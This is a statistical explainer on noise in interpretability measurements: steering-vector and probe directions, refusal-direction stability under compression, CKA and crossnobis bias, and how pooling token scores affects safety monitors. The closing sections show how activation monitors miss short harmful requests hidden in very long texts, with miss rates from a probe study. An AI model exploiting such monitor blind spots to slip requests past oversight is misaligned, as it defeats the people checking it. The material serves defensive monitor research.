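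Testing a probe on the prompts that produced its direction overstates its performance, because the probe then separates the classes by the full inflated length of the averaged difference. At a true separation of 0.5, the probe would reach an AUROC of 0.998 on its training prompts but only 0.52 on new ones. Even the exact direction would reach only 0.64. At a separation of 3, the probe would reach above 0.999 on its training prompts and 0.90 on new ones, and the exact direction would reach 0.98.

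In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun found that steering works better for behaviours whose positive and negative activations separate clearly along the steering vector. He measured that separation on the same activations he used to compute the vector, so it is probably somewhat inflated. The inflation probably doesn't overturn the result, because the activations overlapped considerably for the behaviours that were hardest to steer, and they would overlap at least as much on new prompts. Real activations also tend to vary mostly along a limited number of directions, which makes the inflation smaller than it would be with thousands of equally noisy components.

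### Why two estimates of the same direction disagree

Researchers often compare directions to find out whether two models, or two versions of one model, represent a property the same way. Suppose a researcher splits n prompts per class into two halves and computes a direction from each half. Both halves estimate the same true direction, so without noise the cosine between the two computed directions would be 1.

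The expected dot product is δ². For half of a dataset, the expected squared length is δ² + 4dσ²/n, as before. Dividing one by the other gives, to a good approximation,

$$E[\cos(\hat r_a,\hat r_b)] \approx \frac{1}{1+4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}$$

Noise inflates the measured lengths of the two averaged differences. These lengths form the denominator of the cosine similarity, and noise leaves the numerator unchanged, so the same inflation also makes the similarity too low. Varshney uses "the floor" for the cosine between two directions that differ only because of sampling noise.

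The formula matched simulations in eleven settings to within 0.0015. Two of these settings had 4,096 components and 512 prompts per class but differed in separation. With a strong separation of 30, κ is 112.5 and the formula gives 0.966, which matched the simulation to four decimal places. With a separation of 3, κ is about 1.1 and the formula gives 0.220, which is within 0.001 of the simulated average.

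Two halves of one dataset produce a cosine of 0.22 here, so finding that value between two models would not show that they represent the property differently. It would still be evidence that the directions are related, because cosines between random directions in 4,096 dimensions average zero with a standard deviation of only 0.016. Raising the cosine between halves to 0.95 would take about 350 prompts per class at a separation of 30, and about 35,000 at a separation of 3.

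The formula is a vector version of a result that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. Spearman wanted the correlation between two abilities, but had only imperfect tests of each. He showed that measurement error shrinks the correlation between the test scores by a predictable factor:

$$\text{observed correlation} = \text{true correlation}\times\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the tests, meaning the share of the variance in each set of scores that reflects real differences. For an estimated direction, the corresponding share is δ² divided by the expected squared length of the estimate. Directions estimated from two halves of one dataset have the same reliability and a true cosine of 1, so the formula again gives 1/(1 + 4/κ).

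A researcher can correct a cosine for noise by inverting Spearman's formula, a method called the correction for attenuation. Suppose two directions have 4,096 components and a true separation of 3 each, and come from separate sets of 512 prompts per class. Each direction then has a reliability of 0.36, so an observed cosine of 0.15 corresponds to a true cosine of about 0.42. But dividing by 0.36 also nearly triples the random scatter, and a corrected cosine can exceed 1. When the directions are unreliable, the corrected cosine may be too uncertain to use.

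Agreement also depends on the number of prompts behind each estimate. Varshney's formula gives the agreement between two halves with n/2 prompts per class each, although he describes it as the agreement between two independent runs. Two runs with the full n prompts per class would agree more closely, at 1/(1 + 2/κ), which is 0.36 instead of 0.22 in the weak example.

Because the shrinkage multiplies the true cosine, it lowers the estimate most when the two directions are very similar. *Cosine metric as a structural economic similarity measure* (2026) found the same pattern in a simulation with true cosines of 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. The downward bias in small samples was larger at the higher values. It fell quickly as samples grew, and at 0.99 it was very small with 500 observations.

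### How shared prompts push the similarity up

The downward bias depends on the two estimates having independent errors. Shared data can reverse it.

If a researcher computes one direction for deception and one for sycophancy by subtracting the same neutral average from both, any error in that average enters both directions with the same sign and adds to their dot product. With 4,096 components, 512 prompts in each set, a separation of 3 and perpendicular true directions, the expected cosine is about 0.32. Two independent estimates of the same direction would have an average cosine of 0.36, so a researcher could barely use the cosine to distinguish unrelated properties from the same property. If neither property had any signal, the cosine would be about 0.5.

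Running the same prompts through two versions of a model has a stronger effect, because both sets of prompts are shared. If the noise were the same in both versions, the estimated directions in this example would have a cosine of 0.64 even if the true directions were perpendicular. A high cosine between weak directions may therefore come only from reusing the prompts. Using separate prompts for each direction removes this problem, and the correction for attenuation can then deal with the remaining bias.

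### Does the refusal direction survive compression?

Developers often compress a model before deployment. Quantization stores its weights with fewer bits, and pruning sets some of them to zero. An auditor who found a direction in the original model needs to know whether it still applies to the compressed one.

In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) measured how compression changes the refusal direction, which is the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They computed a candidate direction for every layer and several token positions, then kept the one that best controlled refusals on validation prompts. For two quantized versions of Llama-2-7B, the cosine with the original model's direction was 0.996. For pruned versions of two Llama models, it ranged from 0.337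 to 0.902. They concluded that quantization preserves the refusal mechanism better than pruning does, and used this to explain why quantized models tend to be safer.

Some of that gap may come from the selection step. In most of the pruned models, the best direction moved to a different layer or token position, so the cosine compared directions from different places in the network. The one pruned model whose best direction stayed at the same layer and token position had the highest cosine of the group, 0.902.

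Varshney raised a different objection, that no one can interpret 0.996 without knowing the floor. To see where the floor might lie, he measured the separation between harmful and harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model with 1,536 components per activation. With 256 prompts per class, ρ ranged from 33 to 61 across six layers. The formula gives floors between 0.978 and 0.994 for those values, and splitting the real activations in half gave the same floors to within 0.0008.

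The length bias is negligible at separations this strong. The correction changed the largest estimate of ρ from 61.43 to 61.33 and moved the floor by less than 0.0002. Refusal is an easy case, and the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so they may also differ in style, which would add to the separation.

He then extrapolated the strongest separation to Llama-2-7B, which has 4,096 components. One can assume either that ρ stays at 61 in the larger model or that the separation per component stays the same, which raises ρ to 100.

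| Prompts per class | Floor if ρ stays the same | Floor if separation per component stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.958 | 0.984 |
| 128 | 0.967 | 0.987 |
| 256 | 0.983 | 0.994 |
| 512 | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| 1,024 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

With 100 prompts, a cosine of 0.996 is above both floors. With 1,024 prompts, it is level with one floor and below the other, so the same cosine could indicate a small but real change.

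Chhabra and Khalili state in their description of the data that they used 128 training prompts per class, though they don't repeat it beside the cosines, so Varshney was wrong to write that the study didn't report n. The row for 128 applies Varshney's formula to that number, and the cosine of 0.996 is above both floors. The separation in Llama-2-7B itself is still unknown. The comparison also appears to have used the same prompts for both models, which would raise the cosine through shared noise, so exceeding a floor for independent prompts is a weaker result than it looks.

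### Testing a direction against the model's own floor

Varshney computed the refusal direction in quantized copies of the Qwen model, using 89 prompts per class. Its cosine with the original model's direction was 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.9647 at 4 bits.

Quantization changes each activation by a slightly different amount, which can make the estimated direction noisier without rotating the true one. Varshney therefore measured a separate split-half floor inside each quantized model, instead of using the original model's floor of 0.9825. He did this by splitting each quantized model's prompts in half 200 times. He counted a direction as rotated if the cosine fell below that model's floor by more than twice the standard deviation over the splits.

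| Version | Cosine with original direction | Model's own floor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.9999 | 0.9827 | No movement detected |
| 4-bit | 0.9647 | 0.9803 | Rotated |

The standard deviation for the 4-bit model was 0.0052, which put the cut-off at 0.9699. The observed cosine was clearly below that. The 4-bit model's floor was only 0.0022 lower than the original model's, so extra noise in the estimate can't account for the drop.

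This rule makes it hard to declare a rotation. The original and quantized directions came from the same prompts, so most of their sampling noise cancels in the comparison, while the floor includes that noise in full. The floor also comes from half-sized samples, which are noisier than the full estimates. This makes the 4-bit result more convincing and the 8-bit result less so. A drop of less than about 0.01 below the floor would go undetected, and Varshney claims only that he found no movement at 8 bits, not that the direction stayed the same.

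A cosine of 0.9647 corresponds to an angle of about 15 degrees. If an auditor added the original direction to the 4-bit model, more than 96% of its length would lie along the 4-bit model's own direction, so a detectable rotation may not be a large practical problem. Varshney also ran steering experiments on the quantized models but withheld the success rates because he hadn't checked his refusal classifier against human judgement.

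The cosine doesn't depend on length, so it can't be used to detect whether scores along a direction have shrunk. In the 4-bit model, projections onto the tested direction were on average about 7% smaller than in the original. AUROC can also stay the same when scores change, as Varshney showed in a simulation. Shifting all of a probe's scores by the same large amount left its AUROC at 0.80, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 0.74 to 0.55. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. When he weakened the signal instead, a new threshold recovered at most 37%. He recommends regressing the compressed model's scores on the original model's scores to distinguish a shift from a loss of signal.

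These results come from a single-author preprint on one small model and one pair of datasets, and the quantization was simulated and applied only to the weights. The measured separations were also sensitive to the prompts. Varshney found that some of his harmless prompts were requests to summarise a passage that was missing. Fixing them lowered the separation from 41 to 34 in the earliest layer he measured and raised it from 53 to 56 in the latest, although he had argued that such faulty prompts could only lower the measured separation. Someone who borrows a value of ρ from another study, even one on the same model, should expect errors of this size.

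### How many examples does a stable direction need?

For behaviours weaker than refusal, the best evidence comes from experiments that recompute a steering vector from different numbers of examples. Braun's thesis does this for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each behaviour, he computed a reference vector from 500 pairs of activations, then drew 25 subsets of each smaller size and compared their vectors with the reference. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. He concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for most datasets.

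These cosines are inflated because each subset was part of the reference set it was compared with. Even if the activations were pure noise, a vector from 150 of the 500 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.55 with the vector from all 500. After correcting for the overlap, a cosine of 0.95 at 150 pairs implies a cosine of only about 0.86 between two separate sets of 150 pairs. Similarly, 0.9 at 100 pairs implies about 0.76 between two separate sets of 100. Comparing disjoint subsets would have measured these lower cosines directly.

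The behaviours that were easiest to steer also converged fastest. This fits the formula, since the number of examples needed for a given floor is proportional to 1/ρ². The directions with the weakest effects therefore need the most data, and using the same sample size for every behaviour will make the weak ones look inconsistent.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues used the same model and datasets in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). With 5 to 30 examples, vectors for the same behaviour varied so much that noise hid the differences between ways of writing the prompts. With 200 to 500 examples, the cosine similarity between repeated estimates was above 0.99. If the repeated samples were drawn from one pool, some of that agreement would again come from shared examples.

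They also compared seven prompt formats, some with added instructions or worked examples. Vectors trained on the same questions in different formats had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Each vector came from 250 examples, and with that many, sampling noise is too small to explain a cosine of 0.07 for most of these behaviours. The formats therefore produce different directions, and more examples in one format would only make the estimate of that format's direction more precise. Yet the vectors steered the model about equally well, so a cosine that stays low after correction for noise doesn't show that two directions have different effects.

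Convergence can also be misleading if only one of the two sets grows. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied directions that separate examples of a concept, such as stripes in images, from random examples. They proved that the variance of such a direction falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, and confirmed this on images, tables, text and multimodal data. The result also holds for difference-in-means directions.

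The analysis keeps the concept examples fixed because labelled examples are much harder to obtain than random ones. But the length formula has a separate noise term for each set, so adding random examples reduces only one of them. With 50 concept examples, 4,096 components and an unlimited supply of random examples, the noise floor for the length is still about 9σ, compared with 12.8σ when there are 50 of each. The direction converges as the number of random examples grows, but to a value that includes the errors from the 50 concept examples. A researcher who repeats the calculation with new random examples will see close agreement and may mistake it for accuracy.

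Results can still vary when the direction is stable. Researchers often use these vectors to calculate a TCAV score, the share of inputs for which moving along the concept direction raises the model's output for a given class. An input counts towards the score only if its sensitivity to the concept is above zero. Wenkmann and Garreau showed that if some inputs have a sensitivity of exactly zero, the score can keep varying from run to run however large N becomes, because a tiny change in the direction is enough to change whether those inputs count.

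The usual remedy is to divide the random examples into several groups, calculate a score from each and average the scores. This reduces the scatter, but it applies the threshold before averaging. Each group has fewer examples, so its direction is noisier, and a completely random direction has an expected score of 0.5. For a weak concept, the averaged score should therefore be closer to 0.5 than the score from one direction computed with all the examples.

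## Can noise make two sets of representations look more alike or more different than they are?

Noise can do both, depending on the measure. It makes estimated distances between activations too large on average, so identical representations look different. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a popular similarity score, can make unrelated representations look alike when there are few prompts, and a common correction for this can make matching representations look different. Most of the theory comes from neuroscience, because brain recordings are noisy and scarce.

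### Tables of distances

A representational dissimilarity matrix is a table of the distances between every pair of conditions, such as images shown to a person in a brain study or kinds of prompts given to a language model. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, so their table holds 45 distances. Researchers can use these tables to compare a brain region recorded with 200 channels to a network layer with 4,096 components, because both tables are the same size.

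In *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020) analyse the squared distance divided by the number of components. Noise inflates this quantity, as it does the length of an averaged activation difference. The average increase is σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of prompts for the two conditions.

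When every condition has the same noise and the same number of prompts, noise adds the same constant, on average, to every squared distance. Researchers can then compare two tables of squared distances with a Pearson correlation, which ignores constant offsets. This doesn't remove the bias when the numbers of prompts differ. Suppose an auditor has 100 sycophancy prompts, 100 neutral prompts and 25 deception prompts, and the model's activations don't truly differ between them. The squared distance between sycophancy and neutral will average 0.02σ², while the squared distance from deception to each of the other two will average 0.05σ². Deception will seem to differ more from the other two because it has fewer prompts.

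Correlated noise also distorts the table of distances. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated four conditions with no true differences and a noise correlation of 0.15 between neighbours in the sequence. They then compared how well two theories fitted, one grouping conditions 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, the other grouping 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Ordinary distances favoured the first theory in 76.8% of simulations, because the noise that neighbours share cancels when one is subtracted from the other, making them look closer together than other pairs.

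Tables that share data can look more similar than they are. Neuroscientists often estimate the best score any theory could reach by correlating each participant's table with the group average. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) points out that if the average includes that participant, pure noise gives a correlation of about 1/√n for n participants, or 0.128 for the paper's 61. Comparing each of several training runs of a model with the average of all the runs would inflate the similarity in the same way.

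### Multiplying two independent halves

The cross-validated squared distance avoids the upward bias by extending the split-half product from a single direction to each pair of conditions. The researcher splits the prompts into two halves, estimates the difference between the conditions from each half, and divides the dot product of the two estimates by the number of components.

To see why this works, write each estimate as the true difference δ plus an error ε, as Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam (2016) do in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances*:

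$$(\delta+\varepsilon_A)\cdot(\delta+\varepsilon_B)=\delta\cdot\delta+\delta\cdot\varepsilon_B+\varepsilon_A\cdot\delta+\varepsilon_A\cdot\varepsilon_B$$

The two middle terms average to zero because δ is fixed, and the last term averages to zero because the two halves have independent errors. That leaves only δ·δ, the true squared length.

Neuroscientists often use a version called crossnobis, or cross-validated Mahalanobis distance. It first reweights the components by their estimated noise, so that noisy or redundant ones count for less. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* tested its crossnobis code on 200 simulated datasets with no true differences. The mean distance was 0.028 with a standard error of 0.041, which is consistent with zero.

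A cross-validated distance can be negative, because errors may make the two estimated differences point in partly opposite directions. When the true distance is zero, the estimates scatter symmetrically around zero, as Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) note in *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries*. About half are negative, and they balance the positive ones in the average. Setting the negative estimates to zero would leave an average of about 0.40 standard deviations of a single estimate, the same noise floor as a rectifier's, and discarding them would leave an average of about 0.80. Averaging more distances would not reduce either figure.

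### The price in variance

A researcher can also split the data into more than two parts, multiply every pair of different parts and average the products. With M parts, the ordinary estimate uses M² products, including each part multiplied by itself, and the cross-validated estimate leaves out those M self-products. Diedrichsen and colleagues showed in their 2020 analysis that, for normally distributed noise, leaving them out increases the variance from noise multiplied by noise by a factor of M/(M−1). That variance doubles with two parts but grows by only 11% with ten. The variance from the true difference multiplied by noise stays the same, so the total variance increases by the largest proportion when the true distance is near zero.

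For activations with thousands of components, that price is usually small compared with the bias. With 4,096 equally noisy, independent components and no true difference, the ordinary estimate is too high by 45 times its own standard deviation. Using two halves removes that bias and raises the standard deviation by 41%. (If the activations varied mainly along 50 directions, the bias would be about five standard deviations.)

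Cross-validation can make results worse when the bias is harmless. In the same group's simulations with independent noise, where the bias was the same for every distance, ordinary distances with a Pearson correlation identified the correct theory more often than cross-validated distances did. With correlated noise, cross-validation did better when the data were split into more than two parts. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) also found no advantage under independent noise, with 62.3% correct choices for crossnobis and 63.2% for ordinary squared distances. Crossnobis helped when noise was correlated across voxels, the small cubes of tissue in a brain scan, but that gain may have come from the reweighting.

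An auditor could reasonably use the ordinary estimate if the samples are equal and only the pattern of distances matters, but needs the cross-validated estimate to find out whether a particular distance is zero.

### A better estimator, and one that stays biased

Caplette and Lippé (2026), in *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis*, reduce the variance by rewriting the cross-validated squared distance as the average distance between different conditions in different halves, minus the average distance between the two halves of the same condition. The second average contains only noise, so subtracting it removes the bias.

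If the split is random, two different conditions have independent noise even within the same half. Caplette and Lippé therefore add the distances between conditions in the same half to the first average, making it an average of four distances instead of two. The result is still unbiased but varies less. It was slightly more consistent between sessions of magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields, and closer to the truth in simulations. The method fails if the halves are fixed batches with their own noise, such as when each half uses a different prompt template.

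The correlation distance, one minus the Pearson correlation between two patterns, is harder to correct. It divides each pattern by its own standard deviation to remove differences in overall strength, and noise inflates that standard deviation before any halves are multiplied. By Spearman's formula, if two patterns have a true correlation of ρ and each has a reliability of R, their observed correlation is about Rρ and the ordinary distance is about 1 − Rρ. Two identical patterns with a reliability of 0.5 therefore appear to be about 0.5 apart.

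Caplette and Lippé's cross-validated version subtracts the correlations between conditions from the correlations between halves of the same condition. By the same calculation, this gives about R(1 − ρ), where R is now the reliability of one half. Identical patterns correctly get a distance of zero, but all other distances are too small. If the conditions are unequally noisy, even identical patterns get a nonzero distance, which would be 0.1 with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

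Guggenmos and colleagues earlier tried dividing by the covariance between halves, which amounts to Spearman's correction. With weak signals, that covariance can be close to zero or negative, which makes the distance enormous or imaginary unless the researcher imposes limits. Caplette and Lippé instead accept some bias and reduce it by averaging the trials within each half before correlating. In their simulations, this was more accurate at moderate and high signal-to-noise ratios than averaging correlations between single trials, which reduces the scatter but not the bias.

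### How unrelated activations get a high CKA

To calculate CKA, researchers run the same n prompts through both models. For each model, they subtract the mean activation and compute the dot product of every pair of prompts, which gives an n × n table of similarities. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two tables, K and L, treated as long lists of numbers:

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2\;\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

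A value of 1 means that the tables are proportional. Diedrichsen and colleagues proved in 2020 that this measure is equivalent to comparing ordinary, uncorrected distance tables while accounting for the correlations between distances that share a condition. It therefore has the same bias as those uncorrected distances.

The bias comes largely from the diagonal of each table, which holds the dot product of each prompt with itself. These entries are squared lengths, so they are always positive. For random activations with d components and σ = 1, they are about d, while the other entries scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about √d. If d is much larger than n, the diagonal entries outweigh the rest, and two such tables look alike whatever the models represent.

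Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with random numbers. They compared a table of 1,024 samples and 1,024 features with unrelated tables that had the same number of samples and between 10 and 250,000 features. They also cite an approximation for the score of unrelated data:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{n+1}{d_1}\right)\left(1+\frac{n+1}{d_2}\right)}}$$

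For the simulation, it gives 0.07 with 10 features, 0.50 with 1,024 and 0.71 with 250,000. The score approaches 1 only when features outnumber samples in both sets. Two unrelated sets of random activations, each with 4,096 components and 100 prompts, would score 0.98. Unrelated sets of real activations would score lower because their components are correlated.

Debiased CKA sets the diagonals to zero and adjusts the centring to match. It can range from −1 to 1 and stayed near zero throughout the simulation. Murphy and colleagues then compared two image-recognition networks with human brain recordings of the same pictures. Uncorrected CKA was high even when they replaced the brain data with random numbers. Shuffling the pictures lowered it only slightly for functional MRI and not at all for MEG. Debiased CKA was zero in both controls. When the network and brain data were correctly paired by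 picture, it was slightly positive for functional MRI only.

Comparisons between AI models have the same problem. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that models' representations become more alike as the models grow, but larger models also tend to have wider activations, which raises uncorrected similarity scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffled the pairing of inputs to measure how high each score would be by chance, then rescaled the real scores against a threshold from the shuffled ones. After this correction, the trend in global measures such as CKA largely disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are near neighbours remained. The chance level of that agreement is k/(n−1) for k neighbours among n inputs, whatever the width of the model.

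Their method also corrects for searching over many pairs of layers, so width may explain only part of the change. It sets every score below the threshold to zero, which makes it better suited to testing whether any similarity exists than to averaging many weak comparisons.

Using more inputs also lowers the chance score. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) compared networks on 25,000 samples with 1,024 or 2,048 components. The approximation above gives a chance score of at most 0.08 for those sizes, and the paper's debiased scores for shuffled pairs were no higher than 0.00054.

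### When the corrected score is too low

Debiased CKA corrects for having a limited number of inputs, but not for recording only some of the features. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, showed that it can then be far too low. The denominator compares each table with itself, so every recorded neuron is multiplied by itself, which makes the denominator too large. The numerator multiplies neurons from two separate samples and has no such bias. If both representations have an intrinsic dimensionality γ, roughly the number of directions along which they vary, and a researcher records Q neurons from each, the true CKA shrinks by a factor of about

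$$\frac{1}{1+(\gamma-1)/Q}$$

With 300 dimensions and 200 neurons, two perfectly aligned representations score about 0.40 instead of 1. Chun and colleagues confirmed the formula in simulations, then tested real recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys. They compared recordings from separate sets of electrodes in the same region of the same animal, for which the true score should be 1 on average. The uncorrected and debiased scores were both well below 1 and depended on the number of electrodes. A new estimator that also leaves out products of a neuron with itself gave scores close to 1 even with few electrodes.

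Murphy and colleagues took the zero scores on random data as evidence that debiasing removes the dependence on the number of features. Chun and colleagues object that it does so only when the true CKA is zero. The error multiplies the true CKA, so shuffled and random controls, where the true CKA is zero, can't reveal it.

The objection matters less for language models, because an auditor can usually record every component of a layer. It still applies if the auditor keeps a random subset to save memory, or treats the layer's units as a sample of the units that another training run might have produced.

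The new estimator is still slightly biased, since a ratio of two unbiased estimates is generally biased. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that CKA has no unbiased estimator. They drop the division and use the squared distance between the two similarity tables, which has an unbiased estimator. This estimator's error falls as the numbers of inputs and neurons grow, at a rate that doesn't depend on how complex the inputs are. When responses vary between repetitions, two measurements of each input are enough to keep it unbiased. However, the distance depends on the scale of the activations, so it can be nonzero for two models with the same geometry just because one has larger activations.

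### Does averaging tokens create similarity?

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, had to separate a real gain in alignment from a statistical one. They gave the language model Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions and asked it to imagine each scene. They averaged its final-layer activations over 128 generated tokens and compared the averages with the activations of the image model DINOv2 on the matching pictures. Alignment, measured by debiased CKA, was 0.41 for the averages and 0.29 for the best single token position.

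To check whether averaging alone could raise the score, random noise was added to the averaged activations 100 times. The noise lowered debiased CKA when the pairs were correct and left it about the same when they were shuffled. It raised uncorrected CKA, probably because independent noise adds to the dot product of each activation with itself but has little effect on the products between different captions, so the diagonal of the similarity matrix becomes more dominant.

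The test is good evidence that averaging doesn't create alignment between unrelated sets, but weaker evidence for Wang and colleagues' explanation of the gain, that different tokens carry complementary information. If adding noise lowers the debiased score for real pairs, removing noise should raise it, so part of the rise from 0.29 to 0.41 could come from noise reduction. Averaging over the prompt's own tokens brought no such gain, which counts somewhat against noise reduction, but that may be because the early tokens of a prompt are computed before the model has seen the rest of the caption.

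## How does combining scores across tokens affect weak signals in long texts?

Wang and colleagues' alignment score rose when they averaged activations over 128 tokens. But a safety monitor may have to find one harmful request among a million tokens, and averaging that many scores can make the request's effect too small to detect. Taking the highest score instead gives a harmless text a million chances to produce a high score by accident.

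### The pooling rules

Pooling turns a probe's scores for individual tokens into one score for the text. In the table, $s_j$ is the score of token *j*, $x_j$ is its activation and *T* is the number of tokens.

| Pooling rule | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Last token | $s_T$ |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_j s_j$ |
| Maximum | $\max_j s_j$ |
| Softmax | $\sum_j a_j s_j$, where $a_j = e^{s_j/\tau} / \sum_i e^{s_i/\tau}$ |
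| Attention | $\sum_j a_j s_j$, where $a_j = e^{q\cdot x_j} / \sum_i e^{q\cdot x_i}$ |
| Moving average | $\max_j m_j$, where $m_j = \alpha s_j + (1-\alpha)m_{j-1}$ and $m_0 = 0$ |
| Rolling window | $\max_i \frac{1}{W}\sum_{t=0}^{W-1} s_{i+t}$ |

Softmax pooling is a weighted average that gives more weight to tokens with higher scores. It approaches the mean when τ is large and the maximum when τ is small. Attention pooling learns separate weights, *q*, so the tokens with the most weight may not have the highest scores. The moving average and the rolling window both smooth scores over neighbouring tokens, then take the highest smoothed value.

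*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared all of these except the moving average. Bajwa and Poesio used last-token, mean and attention pooling.

### How the mean loses a short signal

Suppose that *k* of a text's *T* tokens carry a signal δ, the others carry none, and every score has independent noise with standard deviation σ. The expected mean is kδ/T and its scatter is σ/√T, so its signal-to-noise ratio is

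$$\frac{k\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}$$

If ten tokens each carry a signal of 2σ, the signal-to-noise ratio is 2 in a text of 100 tokens and 0.2 in a text of 10,000. The AUROC for telling such texts from harmless ones of the same length falls from 0.92 to 0.56. The longer text would need 100 such tokens to bring the ratio back to 2.

The mean is an unbiased estimate of the average score here, but that average is a poor guide to whether a long text contains a short harmful passage.

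A fixed threshold makes the problem worse. For texts of 100 tokens, a threshold of 0.1σ lies halfway between the harmful and harmless averages, and the monitor misclassifies 16% of harmful texts and 16% of harmless ones. At 10,000 tokens, the average for harmful texts is only 0.002σ, with a scatter of 0.01σ, so the monitor misses almost all of them. Its false alarms also disappear, so someone who tested it only on harmless texts would think it had improved.

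### How the maximum rises with length

When the scores are pure noise, their expected maximum depends on how many there are. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact integral for bell-curve noise, and Chen and Tyler (1999) give a simpler approximation:

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(0.5264^{1/T}\right)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the cumulative probability of the bell curve. The approximation is within about 0.02σ of the exact values, which are 2.51σ for 100 tokens, 3.85σ for 10,000 and 4.86σ for a million. A better-known rule, √(2 ln T), is less accurate at these lengths. For 4,096 draws it gives 4.08, while a simulation in *Asymptotic Estimation of the Maximum of n Normal Random Variables* gave 3.63.

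The noise floor of the maximum score rises slowly with text length, but the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold rises quickly. If a threshold flags 1% of harmless 100-token texts, a harmless 10,000-token text is equivalent to a hundred of them joined together, and it passes only if all hundred would pass. The chance of a false alarm is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This holds for any noise distribution, provided the token scores are independent.

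The better rule for ranking texts depends on how the signal is spread across the tokens. The AUROCs below are calculated assuming independent bell-curve noise and harmful and harmless texts of equal length.

| Signal | Tokens in the text | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ on ten tokens | 100 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 2σ on ten tokens | 10,000 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 5σ on ten tokens | 10,000 | 0.64 | above 0.99 |
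| 0.1σ on every token | 10,000 | above 0.99 | 0.60 |

Taking the maximum score works well when a few tokens carry a strong signal, and taking the mean works well when a faint signal is present throughout the text. Neither method can detect ten tokens that each carry a 2σ signal among 10,000. The highest of those ten scores averages 3.54σ, which is below the average maximum of 3.85σ from noise alone.

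A rolling window can find ten tokens that each carry a 2σ signal if they are next to each other. Averaging the ten leaves the signal at 2σ but reduces the noise to 0.32σ. On average, the highest of 10,000 windows of pure noise then reaches no more than about 1.2σ. If the ten tokens are scattered, however, a typical window holds only one of them, and averaging shrinks its signal to 0.2σ.

Softmax pooling also dilutes weak signals in long texts. For ten signal tokens to receive half of the total weight, each needs about 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token in a text of 10,000 tokens, and about 100,000 times in a text of a million. The same arithmetic applies to attention pooling. Softmax also has a noise floor, because it gives more weight to tokens whose noise happens to be high. In a long text without any signal, its expected score is about σ²/τ.

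### What correlation between tokens changes

Neighbouring tokens in real text share a context, so their scores are not independent. Suppose the noise is identical within each run of ten tokens and independent between runs. A text of 100 tokens then has only ten independent noise values, and a text of 10,000 tokens has a thousand.

For the mean, this correlation divides the signal-to-noise ratios by √10, from 2 and 0.2 to 0.63 and 0.06. For the maximum, it lowers the noise floors to 1.54σ and 3.24σ, so a researcher can use a lower threshold for short texts. But the longer text still has a hundred times as many independent values as the shorter one, so a threshold that flags 1% of short harmless texts will still flag 63% of long ones.

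Correlation within short runs also weakens the rolling window. If ten neighbours share the same noise, averaging them removes none of it.

Some noise may be shared across the whole text, for example because the probe reacts to the text's topic or style. The scatter of the mean then stops shrinking. If this shared noise makes up half of the variance, the maximum still grows, but more slowly, from 1.77σ to 2.72σ instead of from 2.51σ to 3.85σ.

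### Long texts in the Gemini probe study

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their cyber-attack probes only on short texts: 1,928 attacks, 1,206 harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. They also used short texts to choose each probe's threshold, then tested the probe on long texts.

They built the long harmless texts by adding related code to coding queries from their short test set, which brought the average length to more than 900,000 tokens. They made the long attacks in a similar way, placing a harmful request at the beginning, at the end or just before the last block of code.

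| Probe and scoring rule | Long attacks missed | Long harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, scored with MultiMax | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Rolling attention probe, scored with MultiMax | 1.73% | 1.85% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 4.76% | 1.72% |
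| Attention probe trained on long texts | 1.34% | 1.17% |

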